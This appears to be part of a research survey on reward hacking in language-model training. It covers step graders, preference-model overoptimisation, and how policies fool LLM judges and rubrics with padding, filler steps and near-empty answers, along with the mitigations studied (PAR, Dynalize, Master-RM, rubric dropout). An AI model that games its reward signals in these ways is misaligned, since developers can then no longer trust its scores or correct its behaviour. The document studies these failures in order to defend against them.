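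### Do newer step graders hold up better?

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a step grader without human labels or known answers. They inserted a plus or minus sign after each step in a batch of solutions and measured the probability a language model assigned to those signs. They trained the grader to predict where the first error was in a way that maximized this probability across the batch. For comparison, they trained an otherwise identical grader on human labels. They used both graders in PURE, with the minimum form and no known answers.

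| Model in training | Grader trained on human labels | Grader trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacked in under 50 steps | No hacking seen |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacked after several hundred steps | No hacking seen |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacked before training ended | Hacked before training ended |

The two graders were almost equally accurate at picking the best of eight finished solutions, averaging 60.0% and 60.1%. This accuracy may therefore be a poor predictor of how long a grader will remain useful as a reward. Gadetsky and colleagues haven't fully explained why their grader lasted longer. They tested it only with the minimum form, which already removes most of the reward for filler, so the result doesn't show that it would resist filler if the scores were summed.

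*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) targets steps that look plausible but are wrong. Its grader, PRISM, learns from direct comparisons to score correct steps above incorrect ones. This should make the grader less likely to reward mistakes, but it could still give a high score to a filler step that contains no mistake.

### Tying step scores to the answer

Other methods keep the grader but limit the effect of its scores. A common baseline averages the step scores and adds the result to the reward for a correct answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports severe reward hacking with this combined reward, even though averaging removes the direct reward for extra steps. The model's outputs lost almost all their variety, and its test accuracy fell below that of a model rewarded only for correct answers.

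*Beyond Correctness* proposes an alternative called PROF, which uses the step scores only to select training examples. It keeps solutions with correct answers and high step scores, along with solutions with wrong answers and low step scores. The reward comes only from the answer check, so high step scores can't get a wrong answer rewarded. PROF outperformed both the blend and training on answers alone.

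PAPO, another method in Liu and colleagues' survey, uses step quality only to compare solutions whose final answers are correct. In its experiments, training on step scores alone led to hacking and collapse, while multiplying the step and answer rewards gave only small, inconsistent gains. *PRPO* (2026) links such collapses to fluctuating step scores and shifts the credit for each step up or down according to the final answer.

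*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) centres the step scores of wrong solutions around zero, so these solutions no longer earn reward merely because the grader rates fluent writing highly. Comparisons among wrong solutions still depend on the grader's judgment.

### The cost of measuring progress directly

A training system can also measure whether each part of a solution makes the right answer more likely. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, cut each solution at five fixed positions and had the model continue from each cut four times. If two of the four continuations succeeded from the cut before a segment and three succeeded from the cut after it, the segment's credit was 0.25. Filler would leave the success rate roughly unchanged and earn about zero. Adding steps doesn't create more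 segments to reward, because the number of cuts is fixed.

This reward could still do harm. In one experiment, a model trained with a high weight on it scored 12.4 percentage points lower than one trained on answers alone. Greedy accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Padding can't explain the loss, because the responses stayed within 1% of the length of those from runs with a low weight. The model's choices became more random and moved further from its original behaviour, which Singh and colleagues consider consistent with over-optimising the reward.

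The extra continuations also used 91% of the tokens generated in training. After the same number of updates, the progress reward led answer-only training by 1.5 points. But with the same number of generated tokens, training with the progress reward made only 50 updates, compared with 584 for answer-only training, and finished 14.3 points behind. With the same training time, it finished 7.8 points behind.

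Singh and colleagues then trained four variants for as long as answer-only training took to use up its token budget. One variant made only one continuation per cut, and another reused the continuations as training data. All four scored lower than training on answers alone, the closest two by 1.1 points.

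## How do chat models exploit preference models, and does bounding the score help?

Unlike a step grader, a preference model usually scores a chat response only once, when it is complete, so a chat model can't collect more rewards by delaying the end. It can exploit the preference model only through false positives, which are responses that score higher than they should. Bounding the score limits the reward for such a response. In experiments, this often kept training from collapsing, but it can't correct a preference model that ranks a bad response above a good one.

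### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually ask people to compare pairs of responses from a starting model, which has already learned to imitate good ones. The preference model is typically another language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the score *r*. Its training minimises

$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *r_w* is the score of the response the person chose and *r_l* is the score of the other one. The function σ, called the sigmoid, is the earlier formula for the predicted probability of a choice, written in terms of the difference between the two scores. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss *L* is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so training pushes the two scores towards the right order.

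Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to raise its score, usually with a penalty subtracted for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is proportional to the *KL divergence*, which measures how differently the two models distribute probability among possible responses.

People compared only responses from the starting model, so the preference model can become outdated as the chat model changes, as happened with the Pong players. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that collecting more such comparisons may not solve this. Even unlimited data would only produce the preference model that best fits choices between the starting model's responses. Unless that model matches human preferences exactly, a different one would usually better fit choices between the chat model's later responses.

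To fix this, they retrain the preference model with more weight on the old comparisons that resemble the chat model's current output. If the current model is three times as likely as the starting model to write each response in a pair, that pair counts nine times as much. This improved results on a summarisation task and a chatbot task without new human labels. But reweighting can't add information about a kind of response that appears in none of the pairs.

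### The rise and fall of true quality

Tracking the true quality of a chat model's responses throughout training would take a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a preference model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" judge in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a chat model against one of the smaller preference models and used the gold judge to measure the true quality of the chat model's responses.

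The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the small model's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimisation*. They measured how far the chat model had moved from its starting point as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that the gold score *R* followed simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

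"Best of *n*" means sampling *n* responses and keeping the one with the highest score, with no further training. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the preference model's errors reduce it. In the best-of-*n* formula, quality peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to that level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, then confirmed it with *n* up to 60,000.

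Larger preference models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, preference models of every size did little better than guessing. A KL penalty kept the chat model closer to the starting model, much like stopping training early, but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

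Random errors in the scores would make the gains smaller than the preference model predicts, but under simple assumptions they wouldn't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to unfamiliar responses. For example, suppose longer responses are always better within the range of lengths the starting model writes. A preference model may learn that longer is better in general, and the chat model can then lengthen its responses far past the point where length helps. Because the gold judge defined true quality, the experiment left out cases where people themselves prefer a response that only looks good.

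Collecting more comparisons postpones the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles ln *M*, which raises this limit by only about 41%. Allowing *K* to grow much beyond ln *M* adds no achievable gain and risks overoptimisation. In tests with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the square-root curve fitted the peak gains closely. For the smallest preference model, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. Aouad and colleagues tested the law by selecting among sampled responses or reweighting them, so it remains untested on a chat model in training.

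The problem also occurs without a separate preference model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and related methods train the chat model directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also described these methods. Correcting for response length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

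### Paying for length

Length is where false positives come closest to reward accumulation. If the preference model overrates long responses, each added paragraph can raise the score.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured this bias on a set of human comparisons in which the preferred response was the longer one 66% of the time. An ordinary preference model picked the preferred response in 86.8% of the pairs where it was longer, but in only 39.3% of the pairs where it was shorter. The model's overall accuracy was 70.1%, only slightly better than always choosing the longer response.

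ODIN trains a preference model with two outputs whose sum has to predict people's choices. Training pushes one output to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length output and uses the other to reward the chat model. This nearly eliminated the correlation between score and length, but accuracy on pairs where people preferred the shorter response rose only to 45.4%, still below chance. Even so, at similar response lengths, GPT-4 and human raters preferred chat models trained with ODIN to those trained with the ordinary preference model.

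Subtracting a fixed amount from the score for each token also helped, but less than ODIN did. Limiting scores to a fixed range worked only with careful tuning, because a narrow range kept the chat model from learning to write better responses.

### Turning the score into a probability

Preference As Reward (PAR) replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, define the reward as

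$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where *r* is the score of the chat model's response and *r*_ref is the score of a reference response that the starting model wrote to the same prompt. The result is the preference model's predicted probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference. It always lies between 0 and 1.

| Lead over the reference, *r* − *r*_ref | Reward | Extra reward for one more point |
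|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Raising the lead from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 2 to 6 adds only 0.12. The chat model begins as a copy of the starting model, so its early leads are close to 0, where the reward rises fastest. By default, Fu and colleagues average the reward over ten reference responses, but using a single reference response worked about as well.

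They give two reasons for flattening high scores. First, their main training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second network to predict future reward. Very large rewards are harder to predict, and the prediction errors can cause overly large changes to the chat model. Second, high scores are less trustworthy. The predicted probability tracked a separate language model's judgments up to about 0.8, a lead of 1.4 points, and less closely above that.

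### How PAR compares with other transformations

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PAR and several alternatives. After one pass through the training prompts, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each trained model's responses with the starting model's. The win rates below are adjusted for response length.

| Method | What it does | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
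| Starting model | No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | Uses *r* unchanged | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Meanstd | Subtracts the running mean and divides by the standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,183 |
| Clip | Limits *r* to one standard deviation from the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| ODIN | Discards the length output | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| LSC | Uses ln σ of the lead over a high reference score | 47.6% | 1,556 |
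| WARM | Averages the weights of five preference models | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Minmax | Rescales *r* from its running minimum and maximum to 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | Uses σ of the lead over the reference | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The raw score led to long and sometimes meaningless responses. Asked for slides on computer chips in aerospace, one model wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens". Asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, another praised Caribbean beaches at length without comparing the prices.

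Clip's failure suggests that a limit alone isn't enough. (This Clip is different from the method of the same name for step scores.) Its limits follow the running mean, so they rise with the chat model's scores, and the model can keep gaining by pushing its scores up. Minmax also uses moving limits. It did well in the first pass through the prompts, but its win rate fell during a second pass. PAR's reference comes from the starting model, which doesn't change, and its win rate stayed high.

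These figures describe the end of training, where an unstable method looks worst. A developer who saved the raw-score model before it collapsed would have done much better than 0.1%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best version saved during training. Its main benefit is keeping quality high for longer, which gives the developer more time to stop training.

The benefit also depended on the model and the training algorithm. On another dataset, training Gemma2-9B on the raw score with PPO eventually drove its win rate to zero, while its win rate stayed stable with PAR. Qwen3-4B didn't collapse with either reward. With GRPO, the algorithm that DIVER used, PAR only slowed the decline of Llama 3.1 8B. Its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score and ended near 62% with PAR. DPO, which used no preference model in training, reached about 74%.

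Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR helps less here because GRPO has no prediction network to stabilise. GRPO's rescaling, which magnified DIVER's small diversity bonuses, probably matters too. If three responses score 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference, PAR gives them nearly equal rewards of 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999, but GRPO rescales these to −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00. It would have rescaled the raw scores to −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the rescaling undoes most of PAR's flattening.

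### Why a wrong ranking stays wrong

The sigmoid always increases, so with one reference response PAR never changes how the preference model ranks responses to a prompt. Suppose a helpful response scores 2 points above the reference and a string of impressive but meaningless phrases scores 6 points above it. PAR shrinks the meaningless response's advantage from 4 points to 0.12, but a chat model that learns to write it still gets more reward.

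Shrinking the difference can still change what the chat model learns, because other considerations, such as the KL penalty, then count for more. Fu and colleagues set this penalty to 0.005 times the KL divergence from the starting model. To cancel the meaningless response's advantage, its divergence would have to exceed the helpful response's by about 800 units with the raw score, but only about 23 with PAR.

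PAR also discourages exploits that often fail. Suppose a trick scores 6 points above the reference half the time and 2 points below it otherwise. Its raw reward averages 2 points above the reference, the same as the helpful response's. With PAR, the trick averages 0.56 and the helpful response earns 0.88. This effect doesn't discourage a trick that works every time, and correcting such a trick takes information that the preference model's score doesn't contain.

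### Writing penalties as exploits appear

Dynalize adds that information during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, have a large language model look through the chat model's recent responses for bad habits that the preference model seems to reward. It describes each habit as a penalty, much like a rubric item that can only lower the score. A smaller language model then checks every new response against the current list. The reward becomes

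$$r' = r - \lambda \sum_j h_j$$

where *h_j* is 1 if the response shows habit *j* and 0 if not, and λ is 0.5. A response that scores 1.4 but shows two listed habits earns 0.4, less than a plain response that scores 0.9. Unlike PAR, Dynalize can therefore reverse a wrong ranking.

Every five training steps, the larger model examines 32 responses and adds at most one penalty, for a habit it must find in responses to at least two different prompts. A penalty is removed when none of the chat model's responses in a training step triggers it.

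To test Dynalize, Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks where no program can check quality. In clinical counselling, the model replied to a patient, and a preference model based on psychologists' choices scored the reply. In creative writing, it wrote short stories, which were scored by a preference model trained on human choices between stories. The researchers measured quality with separate benchmarks. MindEval rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench rates stories from 0 to 100.

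| Task and training reward | Best benchmark score | Score late in training | Preference model's score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, preference model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Writing, preference model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Dynalize produced lower preference scores but better responses. Its best benchmark scores were also higher than those of ordinary training, so stopping ordinary training at its peak wouldn't have matched it. The language model GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the two benchmarks, so it might have favoured responses that avoided the habits it had listed. Two other judges rated the same counselling conversations and also found a late advantage for Dynalize, of 0.46 and 0.64 points, while GLM 5.2 found one of 0.45. Baldo and colleagues compared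 Dynalize only with the unmodified preference score, so it's unclear how it would do against PAR or whether combining the two would help.

### Harmless habits that spread

Many of the habits would do little harm in a single reply. With the preference model alone, the share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. This habit also grew with Dynalize until a penalty for it was added. Other penalties applied to replies that asked several questions at once, offered a menu of two options or explained psychology without being asked. At the end of ordinary training, more than 90% of replies showed at least one of the listed habits, with an average of over four per reply. With Dynalize, the average was below two.

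In creative writing, the ordinarily trained model eventually used the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. Habits also spread to the reasoning the model wrote before each story, even though the preference model never scored that reasoning. The share of reasoning texts naming the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar habit in widely used chat models. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI found that a reward for good answers in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" style had accidentally favoured such metaphors. That style accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and further training spread the habit to other styles. OpenAI removed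 the reward.

### Retraining the preference model

A developer could use the discovered habits to repair the preference model. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new comparisons, each pairing a high-scoring reply that had none of these habits with a reply that had at least one. They added these comparisons to the roughly 30,000 original ones and trained a new preference model.

The retrained preference model was almost exactly as accurate on test comparisons as the old one (78.6% compared with 78.5%). When a chat model was trained on its scores alone, benchmark quality again rose and then fell while the preference score kept rising. Dynalize found mostly different habits with the new preference model. Many of the old habits made replies longer, but one of the new ones was ending a conversation with a curt "Night." Packing several questions into one reply appeared with both preference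 models. Adding Dynalize to the retrained preference model again gave better results than using its scores alone.

Longer conversations didn't prevent the exploitation either. In another experiment, the chat model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the preference model scored each reply with the earlier ones as context. The reward was the average of these scores, so extra turns didn't add to it. Without the penalties, quality still declined, and the chat model again showed some of the same behaviors, such as asking several questions in one reply.

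Dynalize has to run a judge on every response, which adds to the compute needed for training. Also, the larger model can write a penalty for a habit only after the chat model has shown it in several responses.

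## How do language models exploit LLM judges and rubrics?

A developer can tell an LLM judge what to check through written instructions, whereas a preference model learns what to reward from people's choices. A language model in training can still exploit the judge, either by writing responses that the judge grades incorrectly or by writing bad responses that meet the instructions.

### From a verdict to a reward

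For questions with a known answer, the judge's prompt usually contains the question, the response and a reference answer. The judge replies "yes" if the response agrees with the reference and "no" if it doesn't, and the training code turns this into a reward of 1 or 0. This lets developers use questions whose answers can be written in many ways, where a simple matching program would often mark correct answers wrong.

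In the yes-or-no judges that Li, Wu and Liu (2025) studied in *AdvJudge-Zero*, the verdict depends on the first token of the reply. The judge computes a score *z* for each possible token, and the verdict is "yes" when

$$F = z_{\text{No}} - z_{\text{Yes}} < 0$$

Any text that pushes *F* below zero earns the full reward, even if it contains no answer.

Open-ended questions need a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o write the rubrics from reference answers, including some criteria that name pitfalls to avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that covers both desired and undesired properties:

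$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here *w_k* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g_k* is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 2 for advising a follow-up visit and −3 for recommending a dangerous dose. A response that names the drug and avoids the dangerous dose but omits the follow-up visit scores (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. An empty response scores 0.3 because it also avoids the dangerous dose.

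Both kinds of judge score only the finished response, as a preference model does, so a language model earns no extra reward just by delaying the end of its response. But with a rubric, it can sometimes raise its score by adding facts or disclaimers, since each one may satisfy another criterion.

### Near-empty answers that judges accepted

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a basic weakness in LLM judges when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had learned to write only a phrase that announces a solution, without the solution itself. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking these responses correct even though it had the reference answer to every question.

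They then gave ten near-empty responses, some of them only punctuation, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table shows how often each judge accepted them, on average and in the worst case. The last column gives each judge's agreement with people on ordinary responses, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case | Agreement with people |
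|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Not reported |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | Not reported |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted near-empty answers more than four times as often. Ordinary responses are rarely near-empty, so testing a judge's accuracy on them can miss this problem. Acceptance rates also depended on the questions, with Claude 4 Sonnet accepting 0.7% of the near-empty answers on a mix of subjects and 28.2% on competition mathematics.

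Larger judges weren't safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined good agreement with relatively few false positives, while those with 32 and 72 billion did worse. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts had mixed effects, cutting the average false-positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raising it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

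Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped much more in mathematics than in general reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on the MATH benchmark, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. One possible reason for the large drop on MATH is that a judge that sees the question starts solving it and credits the response with its own answer. On general reasoning questions, the judge often needs the question to make sense of the answer.

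### Training a judge to reject them

To build a more resistant judge, Zhao and colleagues started from 160,000 graded responses. For 20,000 of these examples, they had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions and kept only the first sentence of each. Such a sentence typically restates the task without making progress, so they labelled all 20,000 "no". They trained two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data, which they called Master-RM. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added examples.

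Master-RM rejected nearly all of them and still agreed with people on ordinary responses. But Multi-sub RM, trained on only the original 160,000 examples, accepted just 1.1% of them on average. Most of the improvement over general-purpose models may therefore come from ordinary training as a grader. The added examples mainly lowered the worst-case acceptance rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Li and colleagues tested Master-RM on hundreds of other short strings, which an automated search had found by attacking general-purpose judges. On each of four question sets, Master-RM accepted at least one string for 2% to 10% of the questions. This is a demanding test, because one success in hundreds of attempts counts against the judge. When they instead added the strings to the end of a wrong solution, Master-RM never accepted it.

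### Do policies find these answers without help?

A judge's weakness matters in training only if the policy produces responses that exploit it. Li and colleagues tested whether this happens by training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 500 maths problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge. They did not give the model any exploiting strings. They ran the training ten times with the original judge and ten times with a hardened version, which they had trained to reject the strings from their search.

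| Result on MATH problems | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average false positives per run (of 8,000 responses) | 655 | 42 |
| Runs with at least 200 false positives | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Share of rewarded responses that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| Correct responses | 15.4% | 19.0% |

The policy found exploits on its own that were even simpler than the ones the researchers had searched for. Across these runs and a similar set on grade-school problems, 88% of the original judge's false positives were empty responses. The hardened judge cut the number of rewarded empty responses from 11,594 to 74. Even with the hardened judge, responses still shrank to under 30 words on average in two of the ten MATH runs.

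A stronger policy exploited the original judge less. A model with 7 billion parameters produced between 96 and 191 false positives in each of three runs.

Static tests predicted these outcomes poorly. On almost every maths question, at least one string from the search fooled Omni-Judge, yet a policy trained against it never learned to exploit that weakness. In each question set, fewer than 4% of questions had any string that fooled General-Verifier, yet all five runs that used it as the reward collapsed. The policies in those runs left solutions unfinished, and General-Verifier hallucinated an answer and marked it correct.

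Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, propose that which fake answers a policy learns first depends on their *exposure*, which is how often the policy writes a kind of fake multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose each training step uses 256 responses. A fake that makes up 4% of responses and passes 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. Another that makes up 0.3% and passes 90% of the time earns fewer than one, so the policy should learn the more common fake first, even though it fools the judge less often.

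Lyu and colleagues found that their 1.5-billion-parameter policy rarely produced fake answers naturally, with only 19 of 174,760 responses matching any of the 14 known kinds. Control runs without added fakes showed no exploitation in 300 steps. They therefore trained the policy to produce small amounts of each kind before reinforcement learning, and exploitation then occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs. The kind with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

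All 12 were runs on hard problems. When few responses in a group pass, GRPO's rescaling gives each accepted response a larger advantage, so a successful fake on a hard problem counted about 2.6 times as much as one on an easy problem. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues used a hand-written rule to block the fake that had previously dominated, but another replaced it, and the block delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps.

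Their control runs don't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues' collapses, because the policies, judges and learning rates differed. Some judges are also much harder to exploit. When Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, it accepted the most successful fake on only 1.5% of problems.

### Separating the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric

Rubrics make exploitation harder to identify, because a poor response can score highly either when the judge misreads it or when the rubric omits something relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to separate these two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses but had no influence on training.

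To find the judge's errors, they gave the panel the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

With GPT-4o-mini, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so most of the model's apparent new successes late in training were probably false positives. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

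Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave full credit to responses that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. For example, a judge might accept a response that gives only a drug's dose when the criterion asks for the dose and a warning.

To find gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the trained model with the original, both with and without the rubric. For the medical model trained with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

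The rubrics' weighting may explain this. Criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for accuracy or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. A response could earn credit for each correct item and often lose none for a false claim beside it. During training, responses grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

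Training with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, still led to a smaller loss in quality. In the medical runs, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini. In the science runs, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 respectively. But when the judges had no rubric, even the best of the four trained models beat the original in only 37.6% of comparisons.

The evidence that quality fell also depends on language models, which may share biases. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving until the end of training. This doesn't settle whether quality fell, because HealthBench also gives 76% of its weight to things a response should include. One-sided rubrics were correlated with lower quality, but this doesn't establish that they caused it, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only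 once.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with exact exploitation rates. It tests rubrics on questions that have no valid definite answer, using responses written to exploit the rubrics. The measured rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7%, depending on which model setup decided what counted as exploitation, even though the rubrics, responses and judge's scores stayed the same. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies exploitation by planting known biases in a judge.

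### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to make a rubric harder to exploit by varying which criteria count toward the reward. At each training step, they randomly remove a fraction *f* of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and compute the reward from the rest. They keep the same criteria for all responses to a question, so the scores remain comparable. The judge still grades each response on the full rubric, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

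The idea is that a shortcut for one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to look well organised, no longer earns a reward every time. If *u* is a response's lead over its group in points, before GRPO's rescaling, then under random dropout

$$\text{average lead} = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2$$

where δ*ₖ* is the difference between the response's result on criterion *k* and the group's average. Suppose one response leads by 4 points because of a single criterion, and another because of four criteria worth 1 point each. With *f* at 50%, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is about 2 for the first response and 1 for the second. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from the response that depends on one criterion.

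Dropout shrinks the average lead equally for the shortcut and honest work, so it doesn't make the shortcut less rewarding than honest work. It also can't correct the judge's mistakes, because a response that the judge wrongly credits on every criterion earns full reward whichever criteria remain.

The experiments show the expected slowdown. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to other questions. The table gives the stronger judge's peak scores and its average scores over steps 400 to 600.

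| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout preserved more quality late in training but didn't stop the decline. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The advantage persisted when training was extended to two full passes through the questions. Peak scores barely differed, however, so a developer who stopped ordinary training near its peak would lose little by not using dropout. On medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, possibly because too few remained to describe a good answer.

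Most of the evidence comes from single runs, and results can vary considerably between runs. On medical questions, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 23.2 late in training without dropout. With half the criteria dropped, it averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another. The 7-point gain in science is more than twice the difference between those two runs, but a 2-point gain in medicine could be due to chance.

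Randomly removing criteria works less well when a rubric has redundant ones. If three criteria test for the same thing, dropping each with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or removes each group as a whole. It scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons. But the largest gain was with the 4-billion-parameter medical model, and in an earlier pair of runs with that model, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

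### Repairing the rubric before training

RubricArmor (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Rubric Armor*) repairs rubrics by changing their criteria. In the paper's example, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric adds a check for the location.

The method looks for such gaps before reinforcement learning starts:

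1. A language model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task in an important way.
2. The judge grades the answer. If it gets full marks, a separate quality check, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the flaw is real and serious.
3. If it is, another step revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a review finds that the other valid criteria remain intact.

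The process repeats for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. Dynalize also adds checks for observed failures, but only after they appear in training.

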